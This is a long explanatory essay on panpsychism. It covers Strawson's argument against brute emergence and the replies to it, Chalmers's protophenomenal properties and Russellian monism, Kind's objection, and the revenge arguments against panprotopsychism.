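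When such philosophers ask what their accounts leave out, Strawson answers with a line from Louis Armstrong: "If you gotta ask, you ain't never gonna get to know." That answer will not persuade anyone who sincerely asks. The rest of his argument has force only for physicalists who agree that experience is irreducible.

### The argument in steps

Strawson uses the word "ultimate" for any basic constituent of the universe, whether it turns out to be a particle, a field or a string. He assumes that there are many ultimates and that everything physical consists of them. His argument then runs:

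1. Experience exists.
2. Everything concrete is physical and consists of ultimates, so our experiences consist of ultimates.
3. Physicists discover only the structure of ultimates, so nothing in physics shows that ultimates are non-experiential in themselves.
4. If ultimates were wholly non-experiential, experience would have to emerge from them although nothing in their nature accounted for it. Such emergence would be brute.
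5. Brute emergence is impossible.
6. So at least some ultimates involve experience.
7. It is simplest to suppose that all of them do.

The claim about physics comes from Russell and Eddington. Eddington thought that we know the nature behind the pointer readings in one case, our own brains, where it is conscious. He called it "rather silly" to assume that the nature of matter is inconsistent with thought and then wonder where thought comes from. Strawson agrees. He thinks there is no evidence that anything is wholly non-experiential, and that physicalists create the problem of emergence for themselves by assuming that some things are.

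This part of the argument also assumes that ultimates have hidden natures that physics does not describe. According to Stubenberg, Lycan suggested that a particle may be nothing more than its relations to other things. William Seager argued in some detail that hidden natures are needed, but concluded that Strawson's argument fails without them.

### Why pain is not like liquidity

Strawson uses liquidity as his standard example of emergence that we can understand, because a liquid just is a lot of molecules that slide past one another. In his second example, the smooth surface of a thin sheet of viscous oil breaks up into hexagonal cells of moving fluid if we heat the sheet evenly from below. Surface tension, viscosity and the forces between molecules explain the pattern. In both cases, we can describe the parts and the whole using only shapes, sizes, masses, charges and motions. He says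 this kind of emergence is as easy as getting a cricket team from eleven things that are not cricket teams.

Strawson argues that a list of the shape, charge and motion of everything in the woman's brain would not add up to pain in the way that sliding molecules add up to a liquid. His general principle is that if Y emerges from X, something about X must be sufficient for Y and must make Y what it is. This connection must exist, but human beings need not be able to understand it. Nagel's denial of emergence amounts to nearly the same principle, which Strawson defends at greater length.

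Strawson gives two main reasons why emergence cannot be brute. First, he argues that if nothing about the neurons explains the pain, every pain is a miracle. He says that a miracle by definition violates a law of nature, though these miracles would happen in a perfectly lawlike way. Second, he thinks that anyone who allows brute emergence can rule nothing out, not even concrete things emerging from abstract ones. Neither reason is very strong. A regularity that nothing further explains does not violate a law, since it may itself be a law, and a philosopher can accept one unexplained law without accepting every imaginable law.

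Strawson also compares getting experience from the non-experiential to making things that have size by arranging points that have none. He thinks both ideas are equally absurd. He imagines an opponent answering that many scientists accept something like the second idea about particles. He replies that nothing concrete could exist at a mathematical point, because there is no room, and that anything with a field around it is already spread out. He then considers a more extreme case, in which space emerges from something that is not spatial in any way. He rejects this too, on what he calls the *argumentum a visceris*, or argument from the gut.

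Strawson admits that he knows almost nothing about whether space could emerge, but says that if it did, the comparison with experience would simply be a bad one. Since no result would count against his view of experience, these examples illustrate that view but do not support it.

Critics often compare the emergence of experience with that of life. In the nineteenth century many people thought that living things could not arise from lifeless matter, and biologists have since shown how they could. Strawson replies that biologists have explained life only if we leave experience out of it. If a machine copied a child atom by atom, biologists could explain in detail how the copy breathes, digests and grows, but not why it feels anything. He also points out that in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries many people readily accepted that animals were machines apart from their experience, so the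 two problems did not look alike even then. This weakens the comparison, though it does not show that nobody will ever solve the problem of experience.

Strawson calls the claim that experience can't emerge in this way an unargued intuition. He concedes that, apart from appealing to simplicity, he has nothing more to say to someone who questions it. He relies on it again when he rejects the protoconsciousness view, on which ultimates are suited to producing experience but do not have any.

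### From some ultimates to all

The argument up to its sixth step supports only what Strawson calls micropsychism, the view that some ultimates involve experience. A physicalist could accept this and suppose, for example, that only ultimates with electric charge have experiences. Strawson offers no proof against this, but says he would bet heavily against it, because it seems to him like the idea that only some ultimates exist in space and time. He also thinks it would be a form of dualism, a point on which he had changed his mind since 1994.

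Nagel extended his argument from brains to all matter by arguing that any matter could become part of a living thing. In *Panpsychism? Reply to Commentators*, published in the same issue, Strawson assumes something similar, that all physical reality is at bottom the same kind of stuff. Seager had pointed out that neutrinos are not fit to be parts of brains because they hardly interact with other matter. Strawson quotes the philosopher of physics Jeremy Butterfield, who told him that all particles in the standard model are excitations of quantum fields, as a wave is an excitation of the sea, and that these fields have a good deal in common mathematically. But Butterfield added that physicists recognise several such fields, and that it is unclear whether they will prove to be aspects of one.

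The step to all ultimates works if experience is like energy, which everything physical has, and fails if it is like charge, which some physical things lack. The first six steps don't establish which is the case. A physicalist who accepts micropsychism, however, has already made the larger concession.

Even if every ultimate has experiences, it does not follow that stones and tables do. Strawson says he doesn't believe for a moment that they do. A stone would consist of things that have experiences, as a crowd consists of people, without having any experience of its own.

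### Basic laws linking brains to experience

Several commentators thought that physicalists could accept brute connections. As Stubenberg reports, Frank Jackson proposed that fundamental laws of nature lead from certain complex arrangements of non-conscious things to consciousness. Fiona Macpherson and Colin McGinn suggested that experience might not emerge from anything, but could be as basic as space and time and become attached to brains once they are complex enough.

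Stubenberg doubts that Jackson's proposal differs from brute emergence. It probably doesn't, but this is a problem for Jackson only if Strawson can show that brute emergence is impossible, and Strawson's reasons for thinking so are the weakest part of his argument. In his reply, Strawson says only that he is unsure what Jackson means by "consciousness" and by its being generated.

Strawson has a better answer to Macpherson and McGinn, which is that their suggestion conflicts with what Coleman named smallism, the assumption that the facts about the smallest things determine all other facts. Strawson adopts smallism from the physicalists he is addressing, so he can fairly hold them to it. Someone who gives it up escapes the argument but moves closer to dualism. Stubenberg thinks that dualists may be the readers who appreciate Strawson most, because dualism looks more attractive if physicalists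 must choose between denying experience and accepting panpsychism.

Philip Goff objects that panpsychists are themselves committed to brute emergence, because the experiences of particles would have to give rise to ours.

### How much do we know about matter?

Strawson says that we are deeply ignorant of what matter is like in itself, but also that wholly non-experiential matter could not produce experience. Daniel Stoljar asked how he could know the second thing if the first is true. Peter Simons similarly objected that it is presumptuous to infer, from our present failure to see how natural emergence might work, that there is none. According to Stubenberg, Catherine Wilson found the same point in one of the sets of objections to Descartes's *Meditations*, where the objectors asked how Descartes could know that God had not given certain bodies the power to think, when nobody knows everything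 that bodies can do.

Strawson admits in reply that he does not fully accept that we are ignorant. He concedes that he cannot disprove the suggestion that unknown non-experiential facts might yield experience, but he compares it to saying that a statement might follow from its own negation. This comparison assumes what he needs to show, that the suggestion is contradictory. Liquid water consists of molecules that are not liquid, and this involves no contradiction, so calling the facts "non-experiential" is not enough to create one.

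Stoljar had developed his own position in a book. *Daniel Stoljar, Ignorance and Imagination* (2009), a review of it, sets out the problem as three claims that cannot all be true:

- There are truths about experience.
- If there are, non-experiential truths entail every one of them.
- If there are, non-experiential truths do not entail every one of them.

Stoljar thinks the last claim, and the dualism it encourages, appeals to us because we do not know enough about the physical world. Coleman calls this a wait-and-see solution, in which we wait for the discovery of a non-mental nature in matter that would make consciousness intelligible.

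In a follow-up commentary, *Underestimating the World*, Stoljar agrees with Strawson that people wrongly assume they know in outline what the physical world is like. He also agrees that if human consciousness derives from something else, that thing must have a nature suited to producing it. But he thinks this supports panprotopsychism at best. Matter must be able to produce consciousness, just as it must be able to produce chicken salt. He argues that once we accept that we are ignorant of relevant facts about matter, we lose our reason for thinking consciousness is fundamental.

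This is probably the most damaging objection to Strawson's argument, because it uses one of his own premises. He can still reply that our ignorance is only partial, and that knowing something is wholly non-experiential is enough to know it could not produce experience. But then his whole argument depends on the intuition he admits he cannot defend.

Stoljar also asks why Strawson trusts how things seem in the case of consciousness but not in the case of free will. Many people find free will as undeniable as experience, yet Strawson considers it provably impossible. Georges Rey has pressed Strawson on the same point for years, and Strawson writes that his only reply has been that the two cases are of a completely different order. He could have repeated his answer to Dennett, that seeming to feel pain is already an experience, and added that seeming to be free does not make someone free.

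### Is this physicalism?

J. J. C. Smart, a leading identity theorist, writes in *Ockhamist Comments on Strawson* (2006) that Strawson "is not really a physicalist". Smart holds that experiences are brain processes but denies that they have any non-physical qualities. McGinn complained that Strawson simply wants to call experiences physical, as someone might want to call ocean waves spiritual. David Rosenthal is more sympathetic and accepts in *Experience and the physical* (2006) that experiences are a special case of the physical, though he does not accept panpsychism.

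Strawson treats the word "physical" like the word "gold". We fix what it refers to by pointing at examples, then find out what the examples are like. His examples are tables, chairs and experiences. He acknowledges that this makes it almost trivial that everything concrete is physical, and he lets readers call his view "realistic monism" instead of physicalism. In his reply he drops the word "physical" and speaks only of the experiential and the non-experiential.

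Macpherson made a substantive version of the complaint, arguing that Strawson's view is really property dualism. Strawson answers that property dualism is incoherent unless it is also substance dualism. In his view, a thing is nothing over and above its properties, so two fundamentally different kinds of property would require two kinds of thing. He concedes in a footnote that Macpherson may be right on the ordinary understanding of property dualism. Stubenberg notes that Strawson's view of things and properties is controversial, so property dualists need not feel threatened.

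### Are conscious particles believable?

McGinn called panpsychism "utter balderdash", though he also thought it one of the loveliest views of reality ever devised. He asked what our big brains are for if particles already have experiences. Lycan wondered what a particle's experiences could be like, and Simons objected that there appears to be nothing like experience among quarks and leptons.

Strawson replies that he does not imagine electrons making decisions or photons feeling anxious. He thinks we cannot imagine the experiences of ultimates, just as we cannot imagine those of a sense we lack. They need not be faint, and might be as vivid as seeing bright red. He suggests that complex forms of experience evolved from simple ones along with complex bodies, partly by natural selection. He also says that physicists take equally strange ideas seriously. They do, but they can usually point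 to predictions or measurements, whereas Strawson admits that his proposal gives scientists nothing to test, so the case for it depends entirely on the philosophical argument.

Closer To Truth's *Strawson's Panpsychism* quotes him writing in 2019 that the theory was "newly popular" but that people still widely considered it absurd.

### How Strawson's position changed

Strawson already held in *Mental Reality* (1994) that there must be experience at the bottom of things, though he recalls feeling more embarrassed about the view then. He called his position equal-status monism. Reality is both experiential and non-experiential, and if either side depends on the other in some way, the other depends on it in the same way. *Realistic Materialist Monism* (1999) and *Real Materialism* (2003) kept the same starting point, that realistic materialists must accept that experience is real.

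From that book on, he treated the existence of anything non-experiential as an assumption, and in 2006 he questioned it further. In the paper, he allows that ultimates may have non-experiential features as well as experiences. In the reply, he gives two parallel arguments. Both assume the monist claim that there is only one basic kind of reality, and that nothing experiential can also be non-experiential. The first adds the premise that non-experiential reality exists, from which it follows that there is no experience. The second instead adds the premise that experience exists, from which it follows that there is nothing else. He accepts the second over the first because he thinks that only the existence of experience is certain.

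Strawson calls the result pure panpsychism. On this view, the energy that makes up the universe is experience, and the laws of physics are unchanged but describe how experiences affect one another. He no longer believes, as he did in 2003, that we know something of the intrinsic nature of space just by looking at the gap between our hands.

The only alternative Strawson takes seriously comes from his reading of Spinoza. On this view, all reality is both experiential and non-experiential, and the two are somehow identical. Many philosophers will call this a contradiction, but Strawson is fond of the view and thinks it may be a truth beyond our understanding.

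Strawson consistently rejects neutral monism. In his view, neutral monists have to treat experience as a mere appearance of something more basic, which is impossible because an appearance is itself an experience. This argument works against anyone who thinks experience is unreal, but most neutral monists think it is real, though derived. To answer them, he has to fall back on his claim that experience cannot emerge from anything non-experiential.

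Pure panpsychism also urgently needs to explain how many small experiences could compose a human one. Strawson identifies each experience with the subject who has it, so the woman's pain would consist of countless other subjects. He suggests that having the pain gives her only partial knowledge of it, and that its composition is one of the things hidden from her. He doesn't explain how the composition works. His only argument that it happens is that our experiences exist and, if the smallest things determine everything else, must come from something smaller. He thinks an unexplained step from one kind of experience to another is much easier to accept than a step from no experience to experience.

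## David Chalmers on protoconsciousness

Strawson rejected the protoconsciousness view, the idea that matter could be suited to producing experience without having any. David Chalmers takes it more seriously. In *Pessimism about Russellian Monism*, the philosopher Amy Kind credits the view almost entirely to his work but notes that he does not commit himself to it. Chalmers came to the view from dualism and later considered idealism as well.

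### Information with two aspects

In *The Conscious Mind* (1996), Chalmers argued that experience is a basic feature of the world and called his position a form of property dualism. But as Kind points out, he allowed that the physical and the phenomenal might be "two different aspects of a single encompassing kind", as matter and energy are.

*Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness* (Chalmers, 1995) gives a shorter version of the argument. Chalmers calls his view naturalistic dualism. He thinks that basic laws link brain processes to experiences, and that these laws add to physics without contradicting it. He points out that Maxwell also added to the list of basic things in nature. He then proposes three principles that might help us find the laws.

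According to Chalmers's principle of structural coherence, experience has the same structure as the information that the brain can use to control behaviour and produce reports. Colours, for example, vary in hue, saturation and intensity. Someone who had never seen a colour could still discover this three-dimensional structure, because the visual system analyses light along three axes.

According to the principle of organizational invariance, two systems with the same fine-grained pattern of causes and effects have the same experiences, whatever they are made of. Chalmers supports it with a thought experiment. Suppose a woman sees a tomato as red, but a copy of her brain with silicon chips in place of neurons would see it as blue. Surgeons could turn one brain into the other in small steps. Somewhere along the way there would be two brains that differ in less than a tenth of their parts but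 see the tomato differently. Now suppose the surgeons put both versions of the differing part into one brain, with a switch between them. Each time someone flips the switch, the colour she sees changes. But the pattern of causes and effects stays the same, so she does not say or even think that anything has happened. Chalmers finds it implausible that a person paying attention could miss such a change, and concludes that the original brain and its silicon copy would see the same colour. A critic could reply that people may be worse judges of their own experience than he assumes.

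These two principles apply to complicated systems, so Chalmers does not regard them as basic laws. He proposes the double-aspect principle of information as a basic law instead. He takes the notion of information from Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. An information space is a set of possible states that resemble and differ from one another in certain ways. The positions of a dimmer switch form such a space, and it exists physically because each position makes the lamp glow differently. An information space can also exist both physically and in experience, as the space of colours does in the woman's visual system and in what she sees. Chalmers suggests that at least some information has two basic aspects, one physical and one phenomenal. The red she sees would be the phenomenal aspect of a state whose physical aspect is a pattern of activity in her brain. This would explain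 organizational invariance, since neurons and chips with the same organization carry the same information.

Chalmers calls this principle particularly speculative, and it has two obvious gaps. First, if all information has a phenomenal aspect, even a dimmer switch has experience, and if only some does, we need a rule for which. Second, the principle accounts only for the structure of experience. We can coherently imagine someone who sees red where others see green, with all the similarities and differences among colours unchanged, so structure does not fully capture what red looks like. Closer To Truth's *Chalmers Double Aspect Theory of Information* points out that naturalistic dualism could be true even if this principle is false, because the basic laws might take some other form.

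### Type-F monism

Chalmers had already raised the possibility in *The Conscious Mind* that the intrinsic nature of matter supplies what structure leaves out. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he described the physical world as "a giant causal flux" and observed that we do not learn from physics what the causation relates.

In *Consciousness and its Place in Nature*, Chalmers labels the main views of consciousness with letters. Types A, B and C are forms of physicalism, type D is interactionism, and type E is epiphenomenalism. Type-F monism, which he treats as a separate position, is the view that the intrinsic properties of basic physical things make up consciousness.

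This view explains both what mass is in itself and how pain fits into the physical world. It also gives experience a place among the causes that physical laws describe, without changing any of those laws.

The underlying properties might be experiences, or they might be more basic properties that are not experiences but guarantee them. Chalmers calls the second kind protophenomenal. In 2003 he used "panprotopsychism" for both options, but by 2013 he used it only for the second.

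He also considers a version of type-F monism that attributes nothing unusual to particles and takes experience to be the intrinsic nature of a whole neural state. But if the particles in the woman's brain are enough to move her arm, and their natures do not make up the nature of the neural state, then her pain has no effect on her arm. It could have an effect only if there were gaps in the behaviour of particles, as interactionists expect. Chalmers concludes that the special properties must belong to the most basic physical things.

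### The argument of 2013

Chalmers presented his best-known argument for panpsychism in 2013 as the Amherst Lecture in Philosophy. He calls it Hegelian because it moves from a thesis to an antithesis and then to a synthesis, though he understands that the pattern comes from Johann Gottlieb Fichte and that Hegel thought it simplistic. It runs as follows:

1. **Thesis.** The causal argument supports physicalism, because pain seems to move the woman's arm and physical events have complete physical causes.
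2. **Antithesis.** The zombie argument supports dualism, because a physical duplicate of the woman without experience seems conceivable.
3. **Synthesis.** A certain form of panpsychism avoids both arguments.
4. **New antithesis.** A certain form of panprotopsychism avoids them equally well.
5. **New synthesis.** Both are forms of Russellian monism.
6. **New antithesis.** Russellian monists face the combination problem, the question of how tiny experiences or their precursors could add up to an experience like ours.

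Chalmers offers no further synthesis. In the third and most important step, he distinguishes two meanings of "physical". Narrowly physical properties are structural, such as the tendency to resist acceleration. Broadly physical properties also include quiddities, the intrinsic properties that underlie those tendencies.

When people imagine the woman's zombie twin, they copy her structure, down to the particles. They do not deliberately copy her quiddities, since nobody knows what these are. Chalmers calls this twin a structural zombie. A categorical zombie would share her quiddities too, and it is much less clear that anyone can conceive of one. The zombie argument therefore shows at most that structure alone does not ground pain.

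The causal argument needs a similar adjustment. If quiddities underlie mass and charge, a complete account of why the woman's arm moved must include them. The argument then shows at most that the broadly physical grounds her pain. The two conclusions are compatible, and together they imply that structure grounds experience only in combination with quiddities.

The panpsychist synthesis also requires that tiny experiences ground ours and that they be the quiddities underlying properties such as mass. If they did not ground ours, our experiences would lie outside the chain of physical causes, and panpsychists would face the same difficulty as dualists. If tiny experiences existed alongside mass and charge without underlying them, it would be hard to see how even they could affect anything.

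Chalmers does not think the argument is conclusive. It shows that a Russellian monist could accept what is best in both the zombie argument and the causal argument, but not that quiddities exist or have anything to do with experience. It will also not persuade a physicalist who already rejects the zombie argument and therefore has no conflict to resolve.

### What makes a property protophenomenal

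The fourth step depends on the idea of protophenomenal properties. Chalmers defines these as special properties that are not phenomenal, since there is nothing it is like to have a single one, but that can collectively constitute phenomenal properties, perhaps when arranged in the right structure.

Without the word "special", this definition would cover far too much. Most ordinary physicalists think that mass and charge are not experiences, and that enough particles with mass and charge, suitably arranged, constitute an experience. Mass and charge would then be protophenomenal, and nearly every physicalist who is not a panpsychist would be a panprotopsychist. To prevent this, Chalmers adds two conditions:

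- Protophenomenal properties are distinct from structural properties.
- Truths about them, perhaps together with truths about structure, entail a priori the truths about the experiences they constitute.

An entailment is a priori if reasoning alone could establish it. Suppose Mary, the scientist in the black-and-white room, knew all the protophenomenal truths as well as all of physics. If she reasoned well enough, she could work out what red looks like before she ever saw it.

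The first condition excludes physicalists who think structure is enough for pain, including those who think pain is just a set of functions. The second excludes those who think the brain necessitates pain although nobody could deduce the pain from it. The second condition is especially important for physicalists who think matter has a hidden, non-structural nature that necessitates pain without making it deducible, because they meet the first condition. Chalmers admits that some views of this kind resemble panprotopsychism, but he excludes them all because he finds it hard to draw a line between them.

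| Proposed basis of pain | Is it distinct from structure? | Could reasoning alone lead from it to pain? | Is it protophenomenal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural functions, if pain is just a set of functions | No | Yes | No |
| Neural activity that necessitates pain opaquely | No | No | No |
| A hidden nature that necessitates pain opaquely | Yes | No | No |
| A hidden nature from which someone could deduce pain | Yes | Yes | Yes |

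Philosophers disagree about whether any property could meet both conditions. Kind warns against confusing protophenomenal properties with Nagel's proto-mental ones, which she takes to be experiential to some degree. Nagel allowed that a proto-mental property need not involve a point of view, so some proto-mental properties might fit Chalmers's definition.

### Russellian monism

Alter and Coleman (2018), in *Panpsychism and Russellian Monism*, trace the name "Russellian monism" to a 1997 article by Chalmers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy breaks the view down into three claims:

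1. **Structuralism about physics.** Physics describes the world only in terms of its structure in space and time and how that structure changes.
2. **Realism about quiddities.** There are properties that underlie this structure.
3. **Quidditism about consciousness.** These properties are relevant to consciousness, and on many versions they at least partly constitute it.

Someone can accept the first claim without the second, or the first two without the third.

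According to the encyclopedia, Leibniz made all three claims. He argued that a body's extension consists only of relations among its parts, that the same is true of the parts, and so on without end. He thought that nothing real could consist entirely of relations, and that mind-like substances must underlie bodies. Kant agreed that we know matter only through its relations. He thought "things in themselves" ground both our consciousness and matter as it appears to us, but he denied that we know much about them.

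The three claims do not settle whether quiddities are physical or mental, so Russellian monism has physicalist, idealist, neutral and dualist versions.

| Version | Structural properties | Quiddities | Usual form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicalist | Physical | Physical, though physics does not describe them | Panprotopsychism |
| Idealist | Mental | Mental | Panpsychism |
| Neutral | Neither mental nor physical | Neither mental nor physical | Panprotopsychism |
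| Dualist | Physical | Mental | Panpsychism |

Physicalists have proposed some candidates for non-mental quiddities. Derk Pereboom, for example, considered the perfect solidity that John Locke attributed to bodies.

Chalmers thinks some of the differences among these versions are only verbal, because they depend on what the word "mass" refers to. "The prime minister" can refer to a person or to an office that different people hold. Similarly, "mass" might refer to the quiddity that plays the role of mass, or to the role itself. If it refers to the quiddity, and quiddities are experiences, mass is an experience. If it refers to the role, the same experience underlies mass without being identical to it, and the view looks more like idealism. Someone could also hold that the role and the quiddity are equally basic, which would be a form of property dualism.

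On the version that attracts Chalmers most, mass is the quiddity that plays the mass role. This reverses the usual identity theory, in which Smart defined pain as whatever plays a certain role and left scientists to discover that neural firing plays it. A Russellian monist can define mass by its role and propose that something experiential or protophenomenal plays that role.

One substantive disagreement is whether there is anything it is like to have a quiddity. Panpsychists say there is, at least for some quiddities, and panprotopsychists say there is not. Mixed views are also possible, with some quiddities phenomenal and others protophenomenal.

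### An electron, a stone and a brain

Suppose that an electron in a stone is exactly like an electron in the woman's brain. Panpsychists and panprotopsychists can both hold that the two electrons have the same quiddities. They disagree about whether either electron has experience, and so about where in nature experience occurs.

| | Panpsychism | Panprotopsychism |
|---|---|---|
| Electron | It has an experience of its own, if electrons are among the conscious kinds of particle | It has protophenomenal properties, but there is nothing it is like to be one |
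| Stone | Many of its particles have experiences, but the stone as a whole need not | Its particles have protophenomenal properties, but if they are not suitably arranged, there is no experience in it |
| Brain | The particles' experiences make up a person's experience | The particles' protophenomenal properties are suitably arranged, and make up a person's experience |

The "if" in the first row reflects Chalmers's definition of panpsychism, which requires only that every member of some basic type has experiences. Photons might have them, for instance, and electrons might not. He expects a particle's experience to be much simpler than seeing red, just as seeing red is much simpler than a stream of thought. Kind compares being on a crowded train with staring at a white wall in an empty, quiet room. If the second experience is simpler, an atom's might be simpler still.

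In earlier work, however, Kind doubted that anything so unlike our own experience would deserve to be called experience. If she is right, the two views are closer than they seem, because someone who calls the electron's state an experience may be saying little more than someone who calls it protophenomenal. But the views still differ, since there either is or is not something it is like to be an electron.

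If electrons are conscious, experience exists wherever there is ordinary matter, and it existed long before brains did. On the protoconsciousness view, experience may exist only in some animals, and there was none until protophenomenal properties first came together in the right way. This fits the common belief that stones are not conscious and people are. But panprotopsychists cannot yet say what the right arrangement is, so they cannot tell whether worms or plants have it. Panpsychists are likewise unsure which collections of conscious particles are conscious as wholes.

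### Properties known only by what they do

Critics can turn the Russellian monists' complaint about physics against protophenomenal properties, since Chalmers describes these properties only by what they do for experience and how they relate to structure. Kind argues that it is plainly not enough to be told what they are not. She also notes that any quiddity is distinct from structure, so only the a priori entailment could make protophenomenal properties special.

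Alter and Coleman, who defend Russellian monism, largely agree that we know little, noting that the intrinsic natures of protophenomenal properties are mostly unknown on most versions of the view. Panqualityism is an exception because its basic qualities are of a familiar kind. Chalmers rejects it because he can conceive of redness in any arrangement without anyone being aware of it.

Chalmers replies that our ignorance of these properties is no reason to think there are none. His argument that physics cannot explain experience does not apply to them, because they are not structural. Colin McGinn argued that we could never discover them by perception or introspection. Chalmers answers that we might still infer them from what experience is like, but he allows that they might remain unknowable.

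Our ignorance of protophenomenal properties protects the view from refutation but is not evidence for it. Someone who proposes a particular protophenomenal property can be wrong about what would follow from it, and saying only that some such property exists carries much less risk. Chalmers has recognised that this ignorance helps the view. His later paper *Idealism and the Mind-Body Problem* argues that we may understand experience well enough to see that one conscious subject cannot make up another, but that we do not understand protophenomenal properties well enough to rule out their making up a subject. The protoconsciousness view thus avoids an objection to panpsychism partly because it is less specific.

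### Does Russellian monism bring back the old dispute?

Kind allows that some version of Russellian monism may be true. Its supporters present it as a way past the deadlock between physicalists and dualists, and her main complaint is that the deadlock reappears within it.

Kind starts from the idea that quiddities might be phenomenal, protophenomenal, neutral or physical. Protophenomenal properties are by definition not phenomenal, so she thinks they must be either neutral or physical. She then counts neutral quiddities as physical, using Stoljar's distinction between two ideas of the physical. On the first, physical properties are those that physical theory describes. On the second, they are those required by a complete account of the nature of ordinary physical objects. Neutral quiddities are physical in the second sense because they are part of the intrinsic nature of stones and tables.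 To avoid counting experiences as physical too, Kind adds that nothing fundamentally mental is physical. This leaves phenomenal and physical quiddities. She says readers who dislike calling the second group physical can call it non-phenomenal, because her argument does not depend on the word.

Kind illustrates the result with a dualist who cannot explain how consciousness affects the body and a physicalist who cannot answer the zombie argument. Both solve their problem by becoming Russellian monists. But the dualist thinks that quiddities are experiences and the physicalist thinks that they are not, so they still disagree about whether consciousness is a fundamental part of nature.

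Alter and Coleman answer that Kind's conclusion depends on what it means to get past the old dispute. If it means settling whether consciousness is fundamental, they agree Russellian monism does not do this, but point out that its supporters do not usually claim it does. If it means succeeding where older views fail, they think Kind is wrong. Dualists struggled to give experience a role in physical causation, and physicalists struggled to account for what experience is like. Panpsychists and panprotopsychists can both address these problems by holding that the properties behind consciousness also underlie physical dispositions, without first agreeing on what those properties are.

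Kind and her critics therefore agree on a good deal. She accepts that each version of Russellian monism may improve on the older view it resembles. But Alter and Coleman's answer makes Russellian monism in general more a promising framework than a solution, since its advantages are real only if at least one specific version works. Panpsychists must show that small subjects can make up a larger one, while panprotopsychists must show that something without experience can make up an experience. Neither group has done this, and the choice between their views is the question that Kind says has returned.

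### Where Chalmers stands

In 2013, Chalmers did not settle on one view. Setting aside standard physicalism, he divided his confidence about equally between Russellian monism and substance dualism. Within Russellian monism, he was inclined to think panpsychists face the harder problem, because they must explain how some subjects combine to form another. This gave the protoconsciousness view a slight advantage, but he said he was far from certain.

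In his later paper, Chalmers recalls hearing as a student that philosophers of mind start as materialists, then become dualists, then panpsychists, and finally idealists. He says he has taken the first two steps and "flirted heavily with the third", and he uses the paper to examine the fourth. In the idealism he has in mind, stones exist whether or not anyone observes them, but everything about them ultimately consists of mental facts.

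In one version, micro-idealism, every basic property of particles is mental, whereas panpsychism allows particles to have non-mental properties as well. This makes micro-idealism simpler and avoids the question of how mental and non-mental properties affect one another. But particles are also separated by distances, and Chalmers finds it very hard to see what relation between two separate subjects could amount to a distance.

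Cosmic idealism, the view that the experiences of a single universal mind make up everything, can explain distance more easily. Items within one person's experience have something like spatial relations, as when one patch of colour appears to the left of another. Cosmic idealism also fits the idea in quantum physics that some states belong to whole systems of particles, and perhaps to the whole universe.

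A cosmic mind would, however, be strange. If its experiences match the structure of physics and nothing more, it seems to do little thinking, valuing or reasoning. If it has other mental states, these seem to play no part in making up the physical world. Chalmers also takes very seriously the question of how one universal mind could make up many human minds.

He nevertheless considers cosmic idealism the most promising form of idealism, and about as promising as any form of panpsychism. This is a modest recommendation, because in the same paper he writes that "No position on the mind–body problem is plausible." He applies this to physicalism, dualism, idealism, neutral monism and "none of the above", but adds that each becomes more probable because one of them must be true.

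## Can consciousness come from what is not conscious?

Chalmers was undecided between panpsychism and the protoconsciousness view, and the choice depends largely on whether consciousness can come from something that isn't conscious. Panpsychists think it can't, so they include experience in the basis. Neutral monists and defenders of the protoconsciousness view think it can, provided the basis has the right nature.

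Anyone who thinks consciousness can come from a neutral basis faces a dilemma. If the basis is not conscious, we can ask how a person's pain comes from it, just as we asked how pain comes from neurons. That question was the main reason for giving up physicalism. If the basis is conscious, the question does not arise, but the basis is no longer neutral and the view has become panpsychism.

Neutral monists can't say that experience emerges radically, with nothing in the elements to account for it, because they hold that a mind is only a group of elements in certain relations. Gregory Landini nevertheless reads Russell as accepting radical emergence, so that single events have no felt qualities, and colours and smells first appear in series of brain states. Russell thought nobody could deduce the smell of a rotten egg from the equations of physics, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy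 suggests that he treated such smells as part of his starting point and did not try to derive them. If this is right, Russell's basis already includes smells and colours, and he has to explain only how anyone comes to be aware of them.

### The revenge argument

Strawson and Goff have turned the arguments against physicalism on panprotopsychists, who believe in properties that are not experiences but can together make them up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a "revenge" problem. The zombie version runs:

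1. It is conceivable that all the truths about structure and all the protophenomenal truths hold, and that nobody is conscious.
2. If this is conceivable, it is possible.
3. If it is possible, structure and protophenomenal properties together do not ground consciousness.
4. So panprotopsychism is false.

Panprotopsychists who used the zombie argument against physicalism have already accepted the step from conceivability to possibility, so they have to reject the first premise.

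Whether that premise is true depends on how we think of protophenomenal properties. If we define them as whatever makes up experience in the right arrangement, we can't consistently imagine them in that arrangement without experience. But this definition explains nothing. Robert Howell invented the "schmair", which is just like a chair except that any zombie who sits in it becomes conscious. Nobody would accept schmairs as an explanation of consciousness.

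Kevin Morris and Christopher Devlin Brown have made a similar point against physicalists who believe in protophenomenal properties. If its role in making up experience is what makes such a property the property it is, then experience enters into the most basic facts about matter, which physicalists deny. If not, it seems that a world could have the same properties and no consciousness, so zombies would again be possible. Alter and Coleman, in *Russellian Physicalism and Protophenomenal Properties*, answer that a protophenomenal property's intrinsic nature makes it the property it is. The astronomer Urbain Le Verrier picked out Neptune by its effects on the orbit of Uranus, but those effects are not what makes it Neptune. Similarly, we can pick out protophenomenal properties by their role in making up experience, although their intrinsic nature is something else.

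This reply shows that such properties need not be experience under another name. It also means that their intrinsic nature, which is unknown on most versions of the view, must guarantee experience.

In *Against Constitutive Russellian Monism*, Goff distinguishes transparent concepts from opaque ones. A concept is transparent if someone who has it could work out, just by thinking, what it is for something to have the property. The concept of a sphere is transparent, because anyone who has it can work out that all points on a sphere's surface are equally far from its centre. The concept of water is opaque, because nobody could discover by reflection that water is H2O. Our concept of a protophenomenal property is also opaque, so if we seem to imagine such properties without consciousness, we may be making the same mistake as someone who imagines water without hydrogen. The zombie version of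 the revenge argument is therefore weak until someone proposes a protophenomenal property whose nature we understand.

### What Mary could learn in her room

The other version of the argument uses Mary, the scientist in the black-and-white room. Critics argue that she could learn all the protophenomenal truths there as easily as she learns physics, and still not know what it is like to see red.

Alter replied in 2018 that the two cases may differ. In her room, Mary can learn every truth about structure because scientists can state such truths fully in language that doesn't rely on anyone's having seen colours. Protophenomenal properties are not structural, so perhaps nobody can state all the truths about them in such language. If so, Mary's ignorance of red would not show that these truths leave experience out.

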